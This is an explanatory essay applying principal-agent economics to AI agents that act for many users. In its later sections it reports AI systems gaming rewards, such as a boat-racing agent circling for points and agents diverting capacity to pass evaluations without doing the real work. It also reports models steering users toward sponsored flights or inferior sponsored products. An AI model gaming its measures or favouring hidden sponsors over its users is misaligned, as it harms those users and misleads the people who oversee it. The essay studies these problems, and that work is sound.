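# Principal-agent problems when one AI system acts for many people

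## The principal-agent model, with one principal and with many

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another person or group (the principal) and the two have different interests or know different things. Managers act for shareholders, lawyers for clients and officials for voters. The theory took its modern form in the 1970s, but Adam Smith raised the same worry in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described company directors as "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", and doubted that they would watch over it as anxiously as partners in a small business watch over theirs.

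An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions such as buying, negotiating or voting. The user, the person who delegates a task to it, is a principal in the same sense as a client or a shareholder. The provider is the company that trains, hosts or sells the agent and so shapes how it behaves. Unlike an estate agent or a lawyer, one AI system can act for thousands or millions of users at once. Economists developed principal-agent theory for human agents, and most of it concerns how to pay them, but part of it deals with agents who serve many principals.

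### One owner and one estate agent

A homeowner might hire an estate agent to sell her house because he knows the local market and has time to find buyers. She lacks that knowledge and time, so she is badly placed to judge his work. She does not see how many buyers he telephones, or how hard he presses the last bidder for a few thousand dollars more. If he makes little effort and the house sells for a low price, he can blame a slow market. His effort is a hidden action, meaning one that the principal (here, the homeowner) cannot observe. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

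Hidden information is something that one side knows and the other does not when the task is delegated. Before she signs, the owner cannot tell a skilled agent from a poor one, or whether an agent who suggests a low asking price believes in it or just wants a quick sale. This can lead to adverse selection, in which owners who cannot tell agents apart offer them all a fee that suits the average one, the best agents leave for other work because the fee is too low, and the average quality of those who remain falls. Paying for results helps against hidden action, but the owner needs something else to deal with hidden information, such as a track record, a licence or a trial period.

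Estate agents are a good example because economists have some idea of how large the problem is. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas found in 2005 that American estate agents sold their own houses for about 4.5 per cent more than their clients' houses. Some of that gap may come from differences between the houses that sales records do not capture. But agents clearly have more incentive to work for a higher price when the house is their own. An agent on a 3 per cent commission who works another fortnight to add $10,000 to the price earns $300 if the house is a client's and $10,000 if it is his own.

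Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will sometimes depart from the principal's. The resulting agency cost has three parts. The first is the money the principal spends on monitoring, which they define broadly to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The second is bonding, which is any money the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, as when an estate agent buys insurance against his own negligence. The third is residual loss, the harm to the principal from decisions that still differ from the ones that would have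 served her best.

A positive agency cost therefore does not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Past some point, another dollar of monitoring prevents less than a dollar of loss, and a sensible principal stops there. The useful comparison is between imperfect ways of delegating, or between delegating and doing the job oneself.

### Pay for results

If the owner cannot see effort, she can still pay for what it produces. The standard model of how she should do so is short. Let *a* be the agent's effort, measured by the amount it adds on average to the sale price. The owner does not see *a*. She sees only the result:

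output = *a* + noise

The noise has an average of zero and a variance *v*. It covers everything that moves the price and is not the agent's doing, such as a change in mortgage rates or a buyer who happens to have grown up in the street. The owner pays a fixed sum *s* and a share *b* of the output:

pay = *s* + *b* × output

The agent wants money and dislikes both effort and risk. Effort costs him ½*ca*², where *c* sets how fast the work gets harder. Risk costs him ½*rb*²*v*, where *r* is his aversion to risk and *b*²*v* is the variance of his pay. In money terms he ends up with

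*sb* terms less costs: *s* + *ba* − ½*ca*² − ½*rb*²*v*

For any given *b* he works until a little more effort costs him as much as it earns him in bonus. That happens when *ca* = *b*, so he chooses *a* = *b*/*c*. The owner can foresee this. The fixed sum only moves money from her to him, so both can be better off if *b* makes the total gain as large as possible. The total is the value of the effort minus what the effort and the risk cost the agent:

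*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − ½*rb*²*v*

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best bonus rate:

*b* = 1/(1 + *rcv*)

Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, describes the underlying trade-off as one between incentives and insurance. A bonus rate of one would give the agent full reason to work but leave him with all the risk, while a flat wage would insure him completely but give him no reason to work. The best rate lies between zero and one, and it falls when the agent fears risk more, when luck affects the result more, or when extra effort becomes burdensome more quickly.

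Suppose, for example, that money is measured in thousands of dollars and *c* = 0.05, *r* = 0.05 and *v* = 400, so that luck moves the price by about $20,000 either way (one standard deviation). If the owner could observe effort, she would ask for *a* = 1/*c* = 20 and pay the agent a flat sum for it. That effort would be worth $20,000 to her and cost him $10,000, leaving a gain of $10,000 to share. But she cannot observe effort, so the gain depends on the bonus rate as follows.

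| Bonus rate *b* | Added to the price | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Gain left to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $5,000 | $625 | $625 | $3,750 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 0.75 | $15,000 | $5,625 | $5,625 | $3,750 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Here *rcv* equals one, so the formula gives a bonus rate of one half. Even at that rate, hidden action costs the pair $5,000, half of what they could have gained. Part of the loss comes from worthwhile work that the agent does not do. The rest is the $2,500 it takes to make him accept an uncertain income.

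Who bears the loss depends on the agent's freedom to refuse. Suppose he could earn $3,000, after his own costs, by selling someone else's house. The owner must offer him a contract worth at least that much to him, and has no reason to offer more. She sets the fixed sum at $3,000 and he expects another $5,000 in bonus, but $5,000 of the total only makes up for his effort and risk. She keeps $2,000. She would have kept $7,000 if she could see his effort, so the whole loss falls on her. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes on the model, adds that if the agent's other job were worth $6,000 to him, the two would sign no contract, although both would have gained from one if she had been able to watch him work.

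Better information can lower the agency cost. Suppose an independent valuer can tell the owner how much of the price came from the market, which cuts the variance from 400 to 100. The best bonus rate rises to 0.8 and the gain to $8,000. If the valuer charges $1,000, the agency cost falls from $5,000 to $3,000, made up of the valuer's fee and a residual loss of $2,000. Comparing the sale with similar ones in the same month can also reduce the variance, because it removes the luck that all the sales shared.

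### What the formula takes for granted

The evidence supports the direction of these effects better than their size. Gibbons reviews a study of cotton and corn farming in the American South in 1910. As the formula implies, landlords in states with riskier harvests relied more on wages and sharing the crop, and less on fixed rents, which leave the farmer with all the risk. A later study of the same subject found a great deal of variation that risk did not explain. Incentives do change behaviour: output rose among workers who fitted car windscreens when their employer moved from hourly pay to pay by the piece. The formula fits the pay of chief executives less well. *Incentives for Effort* uses rough values for large American companies and calculates a bonus rate of about 0.068, against an actual average of 0.014. Gibbons cites another estimate of at most 0.003, along with a reply that plausible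 values for risk and effort can produce a rate that low. Because the formula is consistent with such a wide range of rates, it is a poor guide to what any particular manager should earn.

The straight-line form of the contract is also an assumption. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a contract with a jump can do better in the basic model. The principal pays a steady wage and threatens a severe cut if the result falls below a very low threshold. The agent almost always receives the wage, and works because he fears the cut. But agents can game such schemes over time. A salesman who has met his yearly quota can ask customers to date their next orders in January, and one who sees no hope of meeting it may stop trying in October. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later found conditions under which a straight-line contract is best for an agent who acts day by day and sees how he is doing. Gibbons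 finds those conditions quite strong, and thinks the more valuable lesson is that contracts with jumps and kinks encourage gaming.

Another difficulty is that the principal often has no record of what she wants that would stand up in a dispute, so she has to pay for a proxy. Suppose the estate agent can do two kinds of work. One raises both the price and the number of viewings. The other, such as inviting idle neighbours to look around, raises only the number of viewings. The owner can pay only for viewings. If both kinds of work produce viewings equally well, the formula in *Incentives for Effort* sets the bonus rate at half of what the price is worth to her. A higher rate would lead the agent to spend too much effort on inviting neighbours. The rate would be this low even if she counted viewings perfectly and the agent had no fear of risk, because the loss comes from the mismatch between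 the measure and the goal.

The model assumes that the agent wants money, since otherwise a bonus would not motivate him. Risk limits the bonus only if he dislikes it. When *r* is zero, the formula gives a rate of one, and the owner could in effect sell him the right to the proceeds for a fixed fee. An agent who did not mind effort and had no leanings of his own would need no bonus. The fixed sum depends on the job he could take elsewhere. An AI agent does not spend a bonus, get tired, or weigh up a better offer, and its provider's training serves the purpose that pay serves for a human agent. The formula therefore does not apply to an AI agent, but the principal still sees results without seeing conduct, and her measure still only partly tracks what she wants.

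### One agent, several principals

If four siblings inherit the house in equal shares, agree on what they want and give the agent a single contract, the model does not change. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) make this point about companies in *Common Agency*. Shareholders may disagree about almost everything, but economists can treat them as a single principal because a company has procedures for reaching one decision on managers' pay.

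Suppose instead that each sibling makes a private arrangement with the agent. This is common agency, in which several principals with their own interests try to influence one agent. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals see the result but not the agent's action. Each principal independently announces a schedule of payments that depends on the result. The agent adds the schedules together and responds to the total.

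With the straight-line contracts used above, the total bonus from *N* principals who act separately comes to

*b* = 1/(1 + *Nrcv*)

*Incentives for Effort* derives this for principals who each care about a different result, and the same algebra applies to several owners of one house. The four siblings each offer the agent 5 per cent of what he adds to the price, for a total of 20 per cent, whereas they would have offered 50 per cent if they had acted together. His work therefore adds $4,000 to the price instead of $10,000, and the gain left for the siblings to share drops from $5,000 to $3,200. With a hundred owners, the total bonus would be about 1 per cent. Each owner offers too little because they receive only a small fraction of the benefit from harder work but pay the whole extra cost of getting it.

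Principals with separate interests can each penalise the agent for work he does for the others. Suppose two neighbours use the same estate agent to sell their houses, and keep the earlier values for risk and effort. In equilibrium, each neighbour offers the agent two thirds of whatever he adds to the price of her own house, which is more than the half they would have agreed on together. Each also deducts from his pay one third of whatever he adds to the price of the other house, so the net incentive on each house is one third. Each neighbour gains from her deduction because it captures part of the bonus the other pays, and because an agent who works less hard for the other house will accept a lower fixed sum. Few contracts state such a deduction explicitly, but payment need not be in money. The lecture notes give the example of two professors who share a research assistant and can each vary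 the warmth of a letter of recommendation.

A remedy in the notes is to keep the principals' affairs separate. If neither neighbour can see the price of the other's house, or if a rule forbids her to base payments on it, each bonus returns to one half, as the two would have agreed together. According to the notes, this separation is hard to achieve in politics, where everyone can see what everyone else has received.

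Bernheim and Whinston prove more general results. Whatever action the agent ends up taking, the principals together pay the lowest possible price for it, so any waste comes from the choice of action. Principals acting separately reach the outcome they would have chosen together if joint action would have involved no loss from hidden action. In the standard version of the model, that requires one of three things: the agent's favourite action is already the best one for the principals as a group, the agent has no preferences among actions, or the agent does not mind risk. Outside these cases, separate action generally adds a further loss to the one that hidden action already causes.

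An AI agent may fail the condition about preferences even without laziness or greed, because its provider can make it favor some users' tasks over others. The result that an agent with no such preferences can serve any number of principals without loss also depends on bidding. In the model, principals who disagree settle the matter through the payments they offer, so the one who cares more pays more. People who type instructions to a shared AI agent usually have no such way to show how much they care. Even with bidding, the model puts few limits on how the principals divide the gain, so some of them may have reason to resent an efficient outcome.

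If the principals cannot simply cooperate, they can bring in a third party, in one of two ways that Bernheim and Whinston describe. In the first, a "principals' principal" has no dealings with the agent but pays or charges each principal according to the result, so that each takes the others' interests into account. In the second, the principals pay an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. Both arrangements restore the outcome that the principals would have chosen together, and both fail if private deals bypass them. An AI provider has roughly the intermediary's role, since users pay the provider and the provider shapes the agent. But the intermediary in the model earns more when the principals do better, whereas a provider who charges a flat subscription earns the same from a good bargain as from a poor one, at least until the user cancels.

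### Who pays for a check

Checking the agent raises the same problem as paying him. The valuer in the earlier example charged $1,000 and raised the gain by $3,000. A single owner would hire the valuer. Two owners who had agreed on a common contract would gain $1,500 each, so either would pay the whole fee if she had to, though she would rather the other did. Four owners would gain $750 each, so none would pay the $1,000 fee alone, even though the check is worth three times that to the group.

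Suppose a check costs *K* and yields a benefit *B* that *N* people share equally. The group gains from the check whenever *B* is greater than *K*, but no single member will pay for it when *B*/*N* is less than *K*. Monitoring is a public good because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so each member has a reason to free-ride, or leave the expense to the others. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (2011) notes the same temptation among shareholders, who share the gains from a manager's work and would each prefer someone else to bear the cost of motivating him.

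This example divides a fixed benefit into smaller and smaller pieces. With an AI system, the total benefit may grow with the number of users, but the problem remains. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and would save each of a million users $2. The total benefit is ten times the cost, and a contribution of 20 cents per user would pay for the test. Yet no user will spend $200,000 to save $2. The same would be true with a hundred million users, even though the test would then be worth a thousand times its cost.

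The opposite kind of waste occurs when people cannot share or trust one another's findings. Those who check then repeat the same work, and *N* checks cost *NK* when one could have been enough for everybody.

The usual solution is to have someone else do the checking. Douglas Diamond's 1984 account of banks is the classic model of this delegated monitoring. Suppose a thousand savers together finance a business whose profits they cannot see. If each of them inspected its books, they would pay for the same inspection a thousand times, and if each relied on the rest, nobody would inspect them. So they put their money in a bank, which inspects the books once. But the savers now have an agency problem with the bank, because they do not see whether it did its job or what its loans brought in.

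Diamond argues that, under the right contract, nobody has to monitor the monitor. The bank promises the savers a fixed sum and suffers a heavy penalty, such as bankruptcy, if it fails to pay. A bank that neglected to monitor its borrowers would find it hard to keep that promise. But bad luck could also bring the penalty on a careful bank, and this risk is a cost of delegation. Lending to many businesses reduces it. If the returns on a hundred equally large loans are independent of one another, their average varies only a tenth as much as the return on one. As the number of loans grows, failure through bad luck becomes rare, and the cost of delegation per loan falls towards zero. The argument depends on independence, because a bank whose borrowers all fail together gets no such protection from having many of them.

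Other solutions rely more on institutions. Jensen and Meckling explain that managers would choose to hire independent auditors because investors pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they can believe. But the auditors then owe their job to the people they are auditing. Fama and Jensen (1983) studied organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the consequences of their decisions, including professional partnerships, nonprofits and financial mutuals (funds and similar bodies owned by their customers). They argued that such organisations survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. The people who approve and monitor still need a reason to do that work. None of these arrangements removes the problem, but each moves it to a place where it is smaller or easier to see.

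### Human agents who already serve many

Agents of this kind have existed for a long time. A fund manager, for example, invests the savings of many thousands of people and usually casts the votes that come with their shares. Hardly any saver studies what the manager does, because doing so would take days and bring little benefit to one account. In many funds, a dissatisfied saver can easily withdraw her money, which takes business from the manager. She doesn't need the other savers to agree, so withdrawal avoids some of the free-riding, though it only disciplines the manager for failures that savers notice.

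A class action lawyer represents a large group of people who each have a small claim, often against a company. Someone who is due $30 will not read the case file. The lawyer may stand to earn millions, and may prefer a quick settlement with a good fee to a long trial that would bring the clients more. Most of the clients did not choose the lawyer, and a client who leaves the group gives up her share but barely affects the lawyer's prospects. In American federal courts, a judge therefore has to approve the settlement. The judge acts as a delegated monitor whom the public pays, but has to rely heavily on what both sides' lawyers choose to present.

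Elected representatives have the most principals and the sharpest conflicts among them. The same representative acts for a voter who wants lower taxes and one who wants a new hospital. Elections make voters more like a single principal by combining their wishes into one decision, but they happen only every few years and cover all questions at once. Between elections, donors and organised groups try to influence the representative separately, as in common agency. Newspapers, opposition parties and public auditors do most of the monitoring, and each has its own interests.

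Human agents also serve many people, but a fund manager handles a pool of money under one policy, and a lawyer brings one case. An AI agent can hold a million separate conversations in an afternoon, and can bargain for a buyer in one and for the seller in another. This makes it important to ask how the many principals relate to the system and to one another, and there are three arrangements to distinguish.

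### Three arrangements

When a million people ask the same AI model to find them a flat or dispute a bill, a separate copy may work on each person's task. Formally, each copy has an ordinary relationship with one principal. The users need not agree on anything, and one person's result has no direct bearing on what another should want from the agent. This is close to the case in which separate information restored the neighbours' incentives. But the users all depend on the same system, and a fault found in one copy is usually present in all of them, so testing a copy is a public good even among strangers. Users also have less to learn from comparing agents. An owner who distrusts her estate agent can learn something by comparing him with a colleague, but she would learn much less by comparing two copies of a model.

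One AI agent may also serve a group jointly. A tenants' association might let it negotiate with the landlord, or a family might let it manage a shared budget. The agent then has one task, and the result affects every member. If the members have a procedure for deciding together, the group resembles the shareholders whom Bernheim and Whinston treat as a single principal. Otherwise, members instruct the agent separately, and the outcome may depend on who wrote last, who wrote most, or how the provider trained the system to handle contradictions.

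Finally, one system may serve people on opposite sides. The same model may advise an employee and her employer about her pay, or bargain for both the buyer and the seller of a car. A gain for one principal can then be a loss for the other, and no contract suits them both equally well. Giving each side its own copy of the model does not necessarily solve the problem, because the copies share their training and their provider, and the two sides may not know they are using the same system. Similarly, if two lawyers from one firm represented opposite sides, a careful client would ask what the lawyers share.

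A common agent can also serve its principals well while harming outsiders. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, studied competing firms that each independently choose whom to hire to market their products. They found an equilibrium in which the firms use a common agent, pay it by commission, and all set the price that a cartel would have set. Customers pay more even though the firms make no deal with one another, because the shared agent coordinates them.

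## How an AI agent gets its goals: training by a provider instead of pay by the user

A homeowner can change what her estate agent tries to do by changing how she pays him. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight cannot do this. The provider has already trained the agent, once for all its users, to favour some kinds of answer over others. The user chooses the task but had no say in what the training rewarded.

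### From training to instruction

Most AI agents run on large language models. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how providers build them. The provider first trains a neural network to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, which gives it knowledge and skill but no particular job. Further training, called fine-tuning, shapes how it behaves. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the provider trains it to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In another, the provider writes a set of principles and trains the model to choose answers that fit them. The provider can also reward success directly where a computer can check it, such as when code passes its tests.

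A second company may then adapt the model. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that customise someone else's, such as Harvey, which serves law firms. The adapting company may fine-tune the model on its own data, filter its answers, or write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users generally cannot see. A shop or travel site may do this to offer visitors its own agent, which the paper calls a "bowling-shoe" agent, in contrast to one that the user brings along. A bowling-shoe agent has better access to the site's data, but it may steer the user towards whatever suits the site.

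The user's instruction comes last and sets the task. The earlier steps largely determine how the agent interprets that instruction, what it does about matters the user left out, and which requests it refuses. Few users can change those steps, because training a model has a high fixed cost. Stocker and Lehr (2025) note in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that individuals can do little to customise a model beyond wording their requests carefully.

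### What happens to the terms of the pay model

Each term in the standard model of pay has either no counterpart in an AI agent or a counterpart that someone else controls.

| Term | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Persuades him to take the job | None; any payment goes to the provider |
| Bonus rate | The principal sets it for the job | The provider sets rewards in training, before the user arrives |
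| Cost of effort | His time and fatigue | Computing, which the provider pays for |
| Aversion to risk | Limits the best bonus | No income to protect |
| Other job | Sets the least he will accept | None; the provider decides what the agent refuses |

Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents, unlike people, do not value money for what it brings them, although a designer can program one to pursue money as a means to something else. An agent also loses nothing by spending longer on a task. It could start negotiating a summer 2027 holiday rental in January 2026 and continue for months. But a better answer may take more computing, which the provider pays for. The provider can therefore shirk by limiting the computing it uses for a customer who pays a flat fee.

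Training should not reward the measured result as strongly as possible, even though the formula in the previous section gives a bonus rate of one when risk aversion is zero. The formula assumes that the measure and the goal coincide. When they differ, a strong reward can encourage the wrong work, as when an estate agent paid for viewings arranges ones that are unlikely to lead to a sale. Training makes this problem more prominent because good and bad luck in the ratings tends to cancel out over many thousands of examples, while a consistent mismatch between the ratings and what users need remains, and the model learns it.

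A language model may still make choices that look cautious or bold. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models chose between gambles much as textbook economic agents would, along with later work that casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. A leaning toward caution or risk could matter a great deal to someone whose savings the agent invests. But it comes from training, not from how anyone pays the agent, so the user cannot offset it with a different contract.

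### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A provider that designs a reward faces much the same difficulty as a lawyer who drafts a contract, a comparison developed in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). An ideal contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's by stating what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write such a contract. Even a simple promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

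A reward function tells a system in training how much each action in each situation is worth. It has gaps for many of the same reasons as a contract:

- The designers cannot think of everything that might happen.
- Covering another case costs time and money.
- Some things that matter are too hard to express. A court cannot enforce a term that it cannot verify, and engineers cannot train on a value that they do not know how to represent.
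- The designers may expect to revise the reward later, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate.

OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system scored well by circling among the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors in reward design as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, a provider should expect to train on an imperfect reward and choose the one that does the least damage.

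According to economic theory, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative teaching, so a flat salary can be better even though scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a designer may do well to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed, because consideration for other drivers is much harder to reward. Training an assistant on users' ratings presents a similar problem, because a user can judge at once whether an answer was polite and clear but may never learn that there was a cheaper flight.

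Another piece of advice is to sell the firm to the agent, who then cares about the whole return because he keeps it. For an AI agent, this would mean training it on everything people value, which nobody knows how to specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a company that trains a system to label photographs could also reward it for network growth, advertising revenue and avoiding bad publicity, since an offensive label would hurt all three. But because these are returns to the company, the system would learn about its users' interests from them only where harm to users also harms the business.

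### Where the comparison with contracts stops

Suppose a company pays a worker by the box to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed if she broke it. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will need to give AI systems a way to consult such outside norms, because designers cannot write them all into a reward.

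Language models have made some progress on this since 2018, because they learn from text that is full of human norms. Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which crowd workers wrote down which tasks they liked, and a model ranked the available tasks for them. The model could reasonably infer that someone who disliked recording audio would also dislike recording video. So an AI agent can often supply a missing term. But the worker also faces a penalty for breaking the vase, and the agent does not. If its training rewarded something else more strongly, knowing that it shouldn't break the vase may not stop it from doing so.

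A human worker brings her own interests to the job and might hide information while she bargains over her contract. An AI agent starts with no interests of its own, and its designer sets its goal, so in principle the agent's goal matches the designer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict can still arise after training begins. If the stated reward differs from what people want, a system that pursues the reward will sometimes act against their wishes. They call such a system "weakly strategic" because it can do this without a hidden plan or resistance to being switched off.

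Another advantage of contracts is that a new clause usually changes only the behaviour it covers, whereas training can also change unrelated behaviour. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws. When someone later complained to the model about a spouse, it suggested hiring an assassin. Both parties can also read a contract, but the user has no part in the training and may not know what it rewarded.

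### Who pays the provider

The parts of the pay model that don't fit the AI agent apply instead to the provider, a company that wants revenue, bears costs and risks, and can refuse business. What the provider does with the agent depends partly on who pays. A subscriber's flat fee gives the provider a reason to keep her satisfied and to limit the computing she uses. An advertiser pays for the user's attention, and a seller may pay a commission when the user buys.

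Stocker and Lehr use the term "double agents" for AI agents that supposedly serve the user but also give weight to other parties' interests. These other parties, who may include the provider, a platform or an advertiser, are "shadow principals". This is a lopsided form of common agency, because a seller can tie its payments to the result by paying for each sale, while the user usually pays a flat fee or nothing.

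Advertising in AI assistants has grown quickly. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a count of 20,000 advertisers in late August. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users in October. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season, and the increase may not last because the new figure followed the Cyber Monday sales.

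OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should not influence their assistants' answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes ChatGPT's reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching advertisements, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. This keeps advertisers out of the step that writes the answer, but the company still has an interest in conversations that lead to purchases, which could affect how it trains later models.

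There is also a case for advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents it as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion people. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI platforms set prices, examines the effect of a regulator capping advertising. If the model's quality stays the same, users benefit from seeing fewer advertisements. But a tighter cap also gives the platform less reason to provide quality, because advertising revenue helps pay for it. The net effect on users depends on whether the benefit of fewer advertisements outweighs any loss of quality.

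### What sponsorship does to recommendations

A company that wants to influence a model's recommendations can ask it to in the system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They used the system prompt to suggest, but not require, that the model give priority to certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

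The models differed widely in how they treated the same suggestion. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Some models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off. The booking company and the user had given every model the same instructions, so the differences must come largely from training. In effect, each provider had set, intentionally or not, how much weight its model gave a user's money against a business customer's hint.

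Users can sometimes counteract the effect of sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of these experiments on twelve models and added a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or word fragments) long. The request removed the effect on every model, though this remedy did not apply to sponsored products that would harm the user, such as predatory loans. Such a request is easy to make, but users who don't suspect that sponsorship is affecting the model have no reason to make it.

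*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people act on such recommendations. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose one book to receive. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, close to what chance would produce. With a chatbot that merely showed those books first, 26.8 per cent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book. A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5 per cent.

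The harm to readers is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Salvi and colleagues then offered each person a dollar in place of the book, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as anyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly warns against treating the choice of a sponsored product as a measure of harm. In the flight experiment, a user who followed the advice would pay nearly double for an equivalent flight, but no real traveller took part. The book experiment shows that real people follow sponsored advice, but it gives little evidence that they regret it.

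Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its provider. Shahidi and colleagues expected sophisticated agents to resist advertising that carries no useful information. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested this in a simulated online shop. A version of GPT-5.6 bought the best product every time when the shop had no sponsored placement, and 63.3 per cent of the time when it did. In a related test, the agent never bought one inferior product in 60 attempts, but bought it in 48 of 60 when it had a sponsored slot. The provider need not have gained from these purchases. Its training had left the agent open to influence, as a poorly trained human buyer might be.

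### A hired firm that chooses the model

A client may also hire a firm to do a job with AI, without knowing which model the firm uses. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, adapt the pay model to this case. The firm secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens to spend. The client sees only the accuracy of the result and pays the firm a share of its value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x*, but ever more slowly:

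accuracy = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the highest accuracy that the model can reach, and *k* sets how quickly it gets there. Let *t* be the smallest share of the value at which the firm finds it worth spending any tokens on that model. It equals the cost of a token divided by *Mk*. For any larger share *α*, the firm spends tokens until another one would cost more than it brings in. The results are

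accuracy = *M*(1 − *t*/*α*)

firm's profit = *M*[*α* − *t* − *t* ln(*α*/*t*)]

The firm calculates this profit for each model and uses the more profitable one. A bigger share leads it to use more tokens, and it usually also switches from the cheaper model to the better one once its share reaches a threshold.

Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the client. The cheaper model has *M* = 60 and *t* = 0.04, and the better one has *M* = 90 and *t* = 0.09. The firm then switches at a share of just under 42 per cent.

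| Share offered | Model the firm uses | Accuracy | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheaper | 48% | $38,400 |
| 30% | Cheaper | 52% | $36,400 |
| 42% | Better | 71% | $41,000 |
| 30%, if the client can specify the model | Better | 63% | $44,100 |

A client who could specify the model would choose the better one and offer 30 per cent. If she can't specify it and still offers 30 per cent, the firm uses the cheaper model without telling her, and she does worse than if she had offered 20 per cent. The best she can do is offer 42 per cent. Because the firm's choice is hidden, she loses about $3,100, most of which goes to the firm as extra profit or pays for additional tokens.

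Payment by the token, a common arrangement, rewards the firm for long answers and needless reasoning. It also lets a firm bill for an expensive model, run a cheap one and keep the difference. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of public models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They then simulated clients and firms that learned by trial and error, and the simulated parties settled on contracts close to those the theory predicts. This finding depends on the client being able to measure accuracy, which someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday cannot readily do. An ordinary subscription also does not tie the firm's pay to results.

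### Useful work, proxy scores and the market

A company that uses AI agents may have little control over their rewards, just like an individual user. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could restrain agents in that situation. Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. Its agent diverts an amount *d* to an unauthorised task and uses the rest for productive work. The unauthorised task earns a proxy score, for example by passing an evaluation without delivering the software that the evaluation was meant to check. The agent acts to maximise

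*m* × profit(*A* − *d*) + *ψ* log(1 + *d*/*d*₀)

The second part is the proxy score. It rises with diversion at a diminishing rate, and *ψ* and *d*₀ set its size and shape. The owner cares only about profit. The factor *m* is the fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits all firms together. The agent diverts capacity until

*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ*/(*d*₀ + *d*)

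The agent diverts two units if *ψ* = 12, *d*₀ = 1, another unit of useful work is worth 4, and there is no risk of a common loss.

Prices can reduce this diversion. If agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have fewer units of useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. If the value of a unit rises from 4 to 6, the agent in the example diverts one unit instead of two.

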